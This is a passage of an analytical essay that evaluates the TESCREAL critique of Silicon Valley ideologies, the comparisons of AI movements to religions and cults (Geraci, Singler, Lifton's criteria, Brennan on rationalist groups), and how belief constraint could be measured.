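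Torres's reason is that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics. Philosophers use the term "liberal eugenics" for enhancement that individuals choose and no state imposes. Whether this is really eugenics depends on the definition. If the word covers any attempt to improve people's inborn capacities, transhumanism is eugenics by definition and the history of Huxley adds nothing, but a couple's decision to screen embryos for cystic fibrosis is eugenics too. If the word means ranking people and deciding who should have children, Gebru and Torres have to show that transhumanists do this, using what transhumanists have said and done rather than the movement's origins.

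Transhumanism has direct links to some of the other movements. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Goertzel all took part in the extropian movement, and an extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Effective altruism fits the grouping badly. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the acronym, Torres says that effective altruism emerged out of rationalism. But GiveWell is two years older than LessWrong, and Singer's underlying argument dates from 1972. Torres has a better point about Toby Ord, who co-wrote a defence of transhumanism with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before effective altruism existed. So one of effective altruism's founders had transhumanist connections, but its case for giving to health charities has a separate origin.

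Genealogies of this kind are easy to construct. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to a theological dispute of the early to mid twentieth century, which it describes as an unnoticed influence on the political left. A sceptic should ask who read whom, and when, in both genealogies.

### The same people and institutions

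Gebru and Torres are most convincing when they write about people and institutions. Bostrom collaborated with Yudkowsky, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel to work at his Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference series that Torres credits with helping DeepMind win its first funding from Thiel. Another early investor in DeepMind, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded two organisations that study existential risk.

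Anyone can check most of these connections, and together they show that a small, sociable group of people developed several of the seven ideologies. They don't show how often people outside that group adopted the ideas together. Bostrom belongs under almost every letter of the acronym, but a student who joins a university effective altruism group because of an article about malaria may never have heard of extropianism.

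### One vision of the future, or one debate

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres describes an imaginary party in Silicon Valley whose seventeen main guests stand for real people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Elon Musk. The guests argue about whether humans should upload their minds to computers, merge with machines or give way to them. But Torres has them all agree that people should build a superintelligence sooner or later, that conscious posthumans should colonise the universe, and that the result could be a utopia. The description is good evidence that some influential people share this vision, but poor evidence of how common it is, because Torres chose the guests.

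Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. A medieval peasant who heard about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on elections, free speech and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what they share, and TESCREAL can help an outsider in the same way. But the peasant couldn't tell from the term "liberal democracy" what any particular Democrat wants. Similarly, Brennan says, effective altruists often accept the case for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. They can discuss AI with a transhumanist, and even vote for the same policy, while finding the transhumanist's hopes for the future absurd.

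Torres replies that neither Gebru nor Torres ever claimed that all these people hold the same view. Some effective altruists care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and Torres doesn't count them as TESCREALists. In the later defence, a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more new posthuman species. Torres adds that Gebru's interpretation may differ.

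This answers Brennan's complaint, but it also changes who counts as a TESCREAList. In a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres defined the term both as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A GiveWell donor who also reads LessWrong is a TESCREAList under the looser definition, probably not under the stricter one, and not under the posthuman test unless the donor also wants posthumans. Andreessen is a doubtful case under the posthuman test because he insists that people will remain the masters of their machines, though Gebru and Torres name him among the bundle's influential supporters. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post from X that defines a TESCREAList simply as someone who accepts "the Silicon Valley worldview".

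The narrower definition also makes the argument circular. Torres says that all TESCREALists share more or less the same vision of the future. If sharing that vision is what makes someone a TESCREAList, the claim is true by definition and is not evidence of what rationalists or effective altruists in general believe. To test it, Torres would have to identify members some other way, such as by attendance at the movements' meetings, and then find out what those people believe.

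The other obvious objection is that members of the bundle reach opposite conclusions about policy. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research that Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, wants to speed up. Torres attributes the hostility between them to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate their differences. Yudkowsky too wants superintelligence eventually, once researchers know how to give it human values. He has also said that he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing humanity were the only way to create superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life, and if it were a reliable way. Torres thinks the only significant difference between the two men is that Yudkowsky insists on a machine with human values.

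Torres is right about how much "doomers" and "accelerationists" share, which would surprise many readers of newspaper stories about them. But they still disagree about whether governments should close the laboratories this year, and if Yudkowsky is right, everyone's survival depends on that decision. Torres imagines a wall map on which the seven ideologies sit almost on top of each other, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away. The distances depend on which views the mapmaker chooses to compare. Yudkowsky would be next to Verdon on a map of views about the far future, but much closer to Torres on a map of views about what to do now, since Torres, according to Brennan, also supports a moratorium on AI research.

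*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) groups the movements differently. It describes a doctrine that technological change is inherently progressive and superior to every other way of solving problems. Effective accelerationism and transhumanism both express this doctrine. Longtermism can support it, by making AGI a necessity for humanity's future, or oppose it, because of existential risk. This grouping is more useful than TESCREAL for predicting which side people will take on regulation, while TESCREAL is more useful for tracing where the idea of a posthuman future came from.

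*AI Safety, Explained* attributes the shared vision to the AI safety movement as well. Torres points out that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia, and infers that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings this utopia about. That may describe what some of the field's founders hoped for, and Torres limits the claim to the field "as traditionally conceived". But people who adopt a term later can mean something different by it. An engineer who wants an AI system to obey an instruction to shut down is working on alignment, whether or not they want a posthuman utopia.

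### Discriminatory attitudes

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, says that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Much of the evidence consists of statements by leading figures. Globaia's digest mentions 1996 messages on the extropian mailing list in which prominent members ranked races by intelligence and others worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists or Nazis. Bostrom sent the list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated it in 2023, after Torres found it. Torres objects that Bostrom's apology covered the slur but did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

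Torres also quotes a 2002 passage in which Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures among existential risks. The worry is that less intelligent people might have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". But Bostrom added that measured intelligence had been rising, and that human evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. The passage shows that he took a eugenic worry familiar since Galton's time seriously enough to discuss it, but didn't expect much to come of it.

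Better evidence comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that it had tested a system for scoring people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Candidates lost points for an IQ below 120 and for working on poverty or climate change, and gained points for working on AI. This shows an unattractive habit of ranking people by intelligence, and more than one person must have approved the test. Even so, ranking people by intelligence is different from believing that races differ in it. Many universities also select by test scores, so a critic who considers the Centre's system a remnant of eugenics has to say the same of university admissions.

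None of this shows that such attitudes are widespread. To show that, researchers would have to compare members with similar outsiders, such as AI engineers who have read LessWrong with those who haven't. Otherwise they can't tell whether a racist remark on a mailing list reflects transhumanism or the American software industry of the 1990s.

In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise the TESCREAL grouping from the left. Hughes is a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. They accuse critics of linking futurists, eugenics, racism and right-wing politics in the manner of a conspiracy theory, and they argue that every one of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. There is some historical support for their argument.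 J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist, imagined in 1929 that people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and move into space. Hughes and Sennesh were still making their case in 2025, when Bungacast invited them onto *Are We Living in Fast Times?* to explain their objections to the acronym.

Torres calls the charge of conspiracy theory "risible", because the claim describes which ideologies influenced Silicon Valley and doesn't require a secret plan. Torres also says that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. Both replies are fair, but neither addresses the point about progressive wings. Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a *libertarian* version of transhumanism. This is more accurate, but it leaves open how to classify someone like Bernal, who passes the posthuman test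 because he wanted posthumans, but wanted them under communism. If transhumanism is compatible with both libertarianism and communism, a critic can't infer a person's politics from their transhumanism.

### The race to build AGI

Torres's strongest claim for the acronym is that nobody can fully explain the race to build AGI without mentioning all seven ideologies, and Torres challenges the philosopher Seth Lazar, a sceptic, to try. The people described above do belong in any such history. DeepMind's founders moved in these circles, and fear of what DeepMind might do was one motive for founding OpenAI. Torres concedes in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but says profit is only part of the explanation.

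It is easier to show that the people were necessary than that every doctrine was. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, the year Legg and his partners founded DeepMind, when the term "AGI" was already in use. Goertzel influenced the field, but the manifesto came too late to explain how. The word "longtermism" came into use later still, though Bostrom had published its central argument about the size of the future in 2003. A historian could tell this story with transhumanism, the singularity and a list of names, and lose little by leaving out cosmism.

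A movement can also start a project that later continues without it. The first investors in AGI had to believe in an idea that most scientists thought eccentric, so ideology probably mattered a great deal in 2010. Once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, a company could pursue AGI for ordinary commercial reasons. Extropianism probably matters less, and national rivalry more, in explaining why Chinese companies such as DeepSeek pursue it. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these worldviews, which makes it harder to say how much the ideologies still contribute.

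### Whether the beliefs go together in people's heads

R. U. Sirius, a writer with long-standing ties to transhumanism, asked in the introduction to an interview with Torres, "Do a lot of people buy into the whole philosophical bundle?" Sirius planned to poll readers and veterans of transhumanist culture. In defending the acronym, Torres gives a kind of answer by predicting one belief from another. People in Silicon Valley who are transhumanists probably believe in the singularity, those who believe in the singularity probably think that digital posthumans should colonise space, and those who think that probably want to get there by building superintelligence.

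An inference that depends on several probable steps quickly becomes less probable with each one. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who reach each of the three steps also take it. Then only about 51 per cent of the transhumanists hold all the beliefs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). A researcher could measure whether the real figures are higher or lower.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of "constraint". Constraint is the degree to which holding one belief predicts holding the others. Converse also described a dynamic kind, in which a person who changes one belief feels a need to change others. Constraint can come from logic, but he thought it more often had social sources, as when people learn a whole package of opinions from the same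 teachers. A wish to live for a thousand years has little logical connection to a fear of unaligned AI, but someone who learned about both from Yudkowsky may well hold both.

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress with ordinary voters. The average association between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. In this sense, the politicians had ideologies, while many of their voters had separate opinions. The gap supports Freeden's warning against judging an ideology by its best minds.

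To see how the test would work for the bundle, suppose that of 100 people, 50 prioritise AI risk and 30 are transhumanists. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 15 people would hold both. The table shows two other possibilities.

| Invented figures | Strong constraint | Weak constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hold both beliefs | 28 | 18 |
| Give priority to AI risk only | 22 | 32 |
| Transhumanist only | 2 | 12 |
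| Hold neither | 48 | 38 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The correlation compares the share of people who hold both beliefs with the share to expect by chance. With 28 people holding both, it is (0.28 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.57. It could not go much higher, because even if all 30 transhumanists gave priority to AI risk it would be only 0.65. (Converse used a different measure of association, so his figures aren't directly comparable.)

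In the strong case, 56 per cent of those who give priority to AI risk are transhumanists, against 4 per cent of the others, so knowing whether someone holds one belief helps a lot in predicting whether they hold the other. In the weak case, the shares are 36 and 24 per cent, and a critic who assumed that everyone worried about AI was a transhumanist would be wrong about almost two-thirds of them. In both cases, 50 people worry about AI and 30 are transhumanists, so we cannot judge constraint from those totals alone.

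### What the community surveys can show

Effective altruists and LessWrong readers have both surveyed themselves for years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the 2019 survey of effective altruists, which about 2,500 people answered. Asked to pick one broad cause, 41 per cent chose the long-term future and existential risk. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause when the causes were divided more finely. About four in ten respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and more than half of those had moved away from global poverty. Evidently, they could change a central priority without leaving the movement.

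LessWrong readers were also more varied than their reputation suggests. In the site's 2011 survey, which had 1,090 respondents, about one in six named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic. Concern about AI has surely grown since. About a third of respondents called themselves libertarians, a slightly larger share liberals, and about a quarter socialists. These answers suggest that readers at the time did not share a single libertarian ideology.

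These figures are evidence against the idea that everyone in these communities thinks alike, but they don't measure constraint. To measure it, a researcher would need to compare the share of transhumanists among people who prioritised AI with the share among everyone else, as in the invented example. A question that makes people choose one cause is especially unhelpful, since someone who picks global poverty may be nearly as worried about AI.

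These surveys also have a sampling problem, because the organisers publicise them through the communities' own websites, newsletters and groups, and people choose whether to answer. Committed members are more likely to answer and to hold all the beliefs in the bundle, which would make those beliefs look more closely linked than they are. Selection can also make the link look weaker. If interest in AI risk or transhumanism brings people to a website, few of its readers will hold neither belief. Suppose that 30 of the 48 people with neither belief in the strong case never see the survey. The correlation falls from 0.57 among all 100 people to 0.42 among the remaining 70.

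Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. If that were true, a survey there would find almost no correlation between transhumanism and anything else, because there would be hardly any non-transhumanists for comparison. A commenter on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that transhumanists made up 5 to 10 per cent of adults in the area and under 20 per cent of technology workers. Neither Torres nor the commenter cites a survey. A useful survey would sample technology workers whether or not they belonged to any of these communities, and would ask about each belief separately. It could also cover the beliefs of the AI ethics movement, since people who worry about biased face classifiers may not all share Gebru's opinion of AGI.

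## Comparing AI movements to religions and cults

Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who believes in a "posthuman eschatology". Eschatology is the theological term for doctrines about the end of the world. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres, who grew up evangelical and later became a transhumanist, calls TESCREALism a secular religion and says that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Andreessen, whom Torres considers a TESCREAList, also describes his opponents in religious terms. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

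People who compare AI movements to religions or cults often treat three separate claims as one: that beliefs about AI descend historically from religious beliefs, that they resemble religious beliefs in structure, and that the groups holding them work as cults, controlling how their members live and think. Each claim needs its own evidence. Quakerism, for example, is a religion with a long Christian ancestry, but it is not generally considered a cult. A sales company can control its recruits as tightly as any cult without teaching them religious beliefs.

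### Descent from religious ideas

The historian David Noble made the best-known case that the ambitions behind AI descend from Christian ones in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He starts in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena argued that the "mechanical arts" (crafts and practical skills) could help restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon wanted the Church to develop inventions for its coming struggle with the Antichrist. Francis Bacon later hoped that science would give humanity back Adam's command of nature. Noble then turns to nuclear weapons, space flight and AI. He argues that AI's pioneers wanted to free the immortal mind from the mortal body.

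Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, also traces the idea of technological salvation to Christian theology. According to ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he follows apocalyptic thinking from medieval Europe to Cold War anxieties.

Noble is most convincing about the early centuries, because the writers he discusses said openly that they were working towards salvation. His argument gets weaker as it approaches the present. In a Christian country most people were Christians, including most engineers, so an inventor's piety doesn't show that religion caused the invention. Some links are firmer. Nikolai Fyodorov, who founded Russian cosmism, was a devout Orthodox Christian and believed that people had a duty to resurrect all their ancestors by scientific means. Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the English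 edition of *The Phenomenon of Man* by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought evolution was leading towards a union of minds with God. These links connect religion to cosmism and to Huxley's transhumanism, but not to everyone who now fears AGI or wants to build it.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, comes closer to a test by comparing the West with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured things. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci argues that this background helped the Japanese to welcome robots into ordinary life, whereas popular writers in the West expected machines to help humanity transcend it. The contrast suggests that religion matters, but Japan and the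 United States also differ in many other ways. A Christian inheritance may help explain who first had these hopes, but it is evidently not necessary for pursuing AGI, since Chinese companies now do so without it.

### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

It is easier to show that AI movements resemble religions than that they descend from them, because a scholar can show resemblance by comparing texts. Geraci uses the term "apocalyptic AI" for a set of popular science books, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil, that he thinks share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) names three elements of this structure: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The later *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial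 Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) begins the list with a dualism that underlies the other elements.

- **Dualism.** The ancient writers saw a world divided between good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it between mind and body, or software and hardware, and regard the body as a drag on the mind.
- **Alienation.** In the ancient texts, good people suffer under evil powers. In Moravec's *Mind Children*, people suffer because their brains learn slowly and then die. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.
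- **A new world.** God's kingdom replaces the present world in Revelation. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec imagines a "Mind Fire" of intelligent machines sweeping across the universe, and Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up" in *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **Transformed people.** The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies in the ancient texts. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds into machines and live for ever, first in robots and later in virtual worlds.

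Geraci finds further parallels. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect powerful computers to simulate the dead exactly enough for the copies to be as good as the originals, because they think a person is a pattern rather than a particular body. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction. Moravec similarly imagines a comfortable period in which robots serve humanity before biological life ends. The ancient authors believed that God had fixed the course of history, while Kurzweil believes that technology must improve exponentially under his "Law of Accelerating Returns".

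The match is close for these two writers, but Geraci picked them because they fit. He himself notes that Kevin Warwick, another author in the group, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Part of the ancient pattern is also missing. In Revelation, God brings justice by punishing persecutors and vindicating their victims, whereas Moravec's future has no judgement, and nobody gets into it by being good. Another critic, Syed Mustafa Ali, objects that Geraci leaves out the history of race and colonialism.

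The pattern fits the AI safety movement much less well. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) attributes the old dream of escaping the body not only to Moravec and Kurzweil but also to their "more contemporary emissaries", and Yudkowsky does hope for something like it in the long run. But in the catastrophe he warns of, believers die with everyone else. Ancient apocalyptic communities longed for the end because they believed God would bring it about and save them, whereas Yudkowsky wants to prevent the catastrophe. A safety engineer who doubts that companies can control their next model needn't accept any of Geraci's four elements.

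### Singler's fieldwork

Whereas Geraci studied books, Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has done fieldwork among transhumanists and in online groups concerned with superintelligence. She compared the optimism at a transhumanist event with the despair online, where some people expected AI to end the world. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen can seem to have related worldviews, though anxiety about the future is also common among people who share neither.

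Singler's other well-known case is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko speculated that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. If so, reading the argument would put a person in danger. Some readers were distressed, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler compares the argument to older religious ones, most obviously Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Singler also treats the expectation of a superintelligence with plans of its own as "implicit religion", a term for secular commitments that play much the same role in people's lives as a faith.

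The episode shows that people who don't believe in God could frighten each other with an idea very like hell. But Yudkowsky himself said the argument was wrong, and an uproar on a forum isn't good evidence of what most rationalists believe.

### What follows if it is a secular religion

Torres lists the parallels with religion: immortality, a paradise without suffering, a "heaven in the literal heavens", and resurrection for people whose bodies have been frozen. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that this is "much more of an influential religion than most of the religions in the world". He compares the dispute between accelerationists and effective altruists to a skirmish between denominations.

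Whether they are right depends partly on what "religion" means. The AI movements mostly don't qualify if a religion needs a god and worship, and Geraci says that the authors he studies almost uniformly reject the God of the Bible. If a shared hope and a community that gives life a purpose are enough, the movements do qualify, but so do many other groups. Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and he finds this neither strange nor sinister. If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". That definition would also include the abolitionists and the early trade unions. Torres therefore needs to show what is wrong with the content or effects of this secular religion in particular.

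A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy is not enough to show that it is probably false. Geraci makes a good case for doubt in *Engineering Prophecies*, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technological achievements, which earlier prophets could not. The record of failure should make anyone cautious about a forecast that rests on little besides hope or dread. But no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so the unbroken record of failure is weaker evidence against that prediction than it seems.

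Some apocalyptic predictions have been partly right. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells imagined a war in which "atomic bombs" destroyed the world's great cities and the survivors founded a peaceful world state. The plot follows the apocalyptic pattern of destruction followed by a new kingdom. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year. Wells correctly predicted atomic bombs, but not the world state. Readers would have had to study the physics and the politics to tell which prediction was right, because they couldn't have judged it from the shape of the story.

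Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, AGI, always seems to lie in the future. This would be a serious criticism if forecasters kept postponing the date, as failed prophets do. But *The Economist*'s leader in Hindustan Times, though critical of effective altruists, credits them with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress correctly, and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts. This is evidence that their reasoning about AI reflects reality to some extent, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction, which is a further prediction.

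### The accusation that effective altruism is a cult

In December 2025, Torres published a long article titled "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why". Torres repeats the charge in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists, and much of the case concerns leaders who preached modesty but did not live modestly. MacAskill recruited Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012 and encouraged him to get rich so that he could give money away. Bankman-Fried's admirers then described his frugal habits while he lived in a $35 million penthouse. The Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation quietly bought a manor house near Oxford, which Torres calls a castle, for about $18.5 million.

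The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* has a similar list, adding group houses, polyamory and a 2023 *Time* report of sexual harassment and abuse. Its reviewer finds it hard not to think "cult". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?*, written from the political right, calls effective altruism a "secular cult" that recruits undergraduates and makes apocalyptic prophecies.

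Some of this is damning, and abuse in a group house is far worse than an expensive manor. But it is mostly evidence of hypocrisy, bad judgement and odd opinions, which a movement can have without being a cult. A cult makes it difficult for disillusioned members to leave, whereas viewers who see through a hypocritical televangelist can stop watching.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal uses the word "cult" more broadly. She describes an "AI cult" of billionaires who expect to merge with superintelligent machines and have the power to act on that belief. She considers this cult and the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement, the two main components of what she calls technofascism. She objects that officials accept the cult's conclusions, such as that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, without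 examining the beliefs behind them. She is right that officials should examine those beliefs, particularly when SpaceX can sell shares partly on the promise of AGI.

But Maréchal describes AGI as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", and much of the resemblance to religion comes from that description. Someone can expect a machine to do most office work without believing that it will be conscious or all-powerful. Maréchal's main objection is that a few people have so much power, and it doesn't depend on the word "cult", since Musk's companies would be just as powerful whatever his beliefs.

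### Lifton's eight marks

A fairer test needs criteria that the critic didn't design for the case. The most widely used come from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed Westerners and Chinese intellectuals who had been through the Communist programme of "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described eight marks of the environments that did this to people:

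1. **Milieu control:** the group controls what members hear and whom they talk to.
2. **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to prove the group's higher purpose.
3. **Demand for purity:** members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach, and feel guilty when they fall short.
4. **Confession:** members must expose their private thoughts and faults to the group.
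5. **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question and supposedly has the exactness of science.
6. **Loaded language:** jargon and stock phrases bring thinking to a stop.
7. **Doctrine over person:** when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
8. **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders count for little or nothing.

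Lifton was describing what happens when these marks combine. Showing only one or two of them doesn't make a group a cult, since most professions have jargon and many churches have confession.

### The small groups that Brennan studied

The best evidence about AI movements comes from an insider. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), in the magazine *Asterisk*, draws on interviews with ten people associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Perhaps half a dozen small groups had developed very strange beliefs. They included the Zizians, whom the authorities link to six violent deaths; a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus; and Leverage Research, which set out to develop a complete theory of psychology.

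Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised with each other, and the organisation provided their meals, transport and help in a crisis. They examined each other's minds in "debugging" sessions that could last for hours. In "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner could report not loving them and end the relationship. Some researchers came to believe that mental processes, which they called demons, at first as a metaphor, could pass from one person to another. Groups kept their research secret from each other, so the saner groups couldn't check the others.

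Brennan gives several causes. Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, seemed to promise that people could learn to think so well that they would help decide humanity's future. This attracted some people with serious problems and nowhere else to go. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on what their beliefs imply, even when that is unusual. People who distrust ordinary experts may look for a better authority and find a charismatic one. And to someone who believes AI is about to kill everyone, almost any sacrifice to prevent it can look small.

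Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main problem and that isolation only made it worse. Academics who study such groups often think isolation is the main problem and beliefs are secondary. Brennan's comparisons give the academics some support. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he fully believed that the future depended on his work. He learned to program, recovered, and now has an ordinary job and gives to charity. Within Leverage, a team that worked on a cryptocurrency did better than teams that spent their days on each other's psychology. If people with much the same beliefs did well in one group and badly in another, the beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though they may still matter a great deal once a group has isolated itself.

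Ten interviews can't establish how common such groups are. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and friends, which made them unusually candid but Brennan less detached. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Testing that would require counting abusive groups in equally large networks of, say, yoga students or political activists, which nobody seems to have done.

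### Running the checklist on climate activists

Lifton's marks are useful only if they don't make every committed movement look like a cult. One way to test this is to apply them to Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018 and also warns of catastrophe, asks for sacrifice and attracts idealistic young people. The ratings below are rough judgements based on public practices and, for Leverage, on Brennan's account of its worst research groups.

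| Lifton's mark | Leverage's worst groups | Effective altruism | Extinction Rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Mystical manipulation | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Demand for purity | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Confession | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Sacred science | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Loaded language | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Doctrine over person | Strong | Partial | Partial |
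| Dispensing of existence | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Effective altruists can feel guilty for giving too little, and climate activists may feel ashamed of flying, although one of Extinction Rebellion's founding principles is to avoid "blaming and shaming". Both movements claim the authority of science or mathematics, and some climate activists have predicted far more deaths than climate scientists do. Both also have their own terms, such as "value-aligned" among effective altruists and "rebels" for members of Extinction Rebellion. Effective altruists may set aside loyalty to friends because they calculate that strangers should come first, and Extinction Rebellion's members may go to prison for the cause.

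Neither movement scores highly on milieu control, usually the most important mark of a cult. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026) describes effective altruists arriving for an October 2025 conference at a Sheraton hotel near Times Square, which is not an isolated setting. They also argue about their movement's faults at length on a public forum. Critics do face real pressures, though. Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a critique of research on existential risk in 2021, reported that colleagues had warned them it might cost them funding. When one foundation pays for much of a field, people who work in that field have a reason to keep quiet even without thought reform.

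Another judge might change several of these ratings, but would have trouble rating effective altruism as similar to Leverage without doing the same for Extinction Rebellion. The checklist therefore distinguishes small closed groups from large open movements, but does little to distinguish large movements from one another. Torres's charge is plausible for particular households and organisations around the rationalist community, but much weaker for someone who gives to GiveWell and goes to a conference once a year.

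Accelerationists and their critics also resemble cults in some ways. Effective accelerationists dismiss opponents as "doomers" and claim the authority of thermodynamics, but people join the movement by editing a username, so it has almost no control over them. Maréchal and Torres also use loaded terms, and "technofascism" can end a discussion as quickly as "doomer" can. Lifton called such phrases "thought-terminating clichés". The word "cult" is often one too, because people who apply it to a group tend to stop asking whether its members are right.

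## How sociologists study the communities that hold the beliefs

Sociologists of science ask how a group's members come to treat some claims as knowledge, and how those claims reach people with power. These questions apply to particle physicists as much as to rationalists, so asking them implies no criticism. Sociologists of science seldom ask whether a group is a cult. Most of their research on AI movements uses one of three concepts.

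An *epistemic culture* is the set of practices by which people in a field decide what they know. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), where she compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge collaborations and spent much of their time studying the errors of their detectors. The biologists worked at their own benches, and when an experiment failed, they tended to change the procedure and try again without finding out exactly why. Someone who reads only a movement's manifestos will miss habits of this kind, such as whether members count a blog post as evidence and whose objections they answer.

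An *epistemic community* is a network of experts who influence policy. The usual definition, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes, requires "recognised expertise" and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term with cases such as the atmospheric scientists who persuaded governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The concept helps explain how a claim in a movement's texts gets into law.

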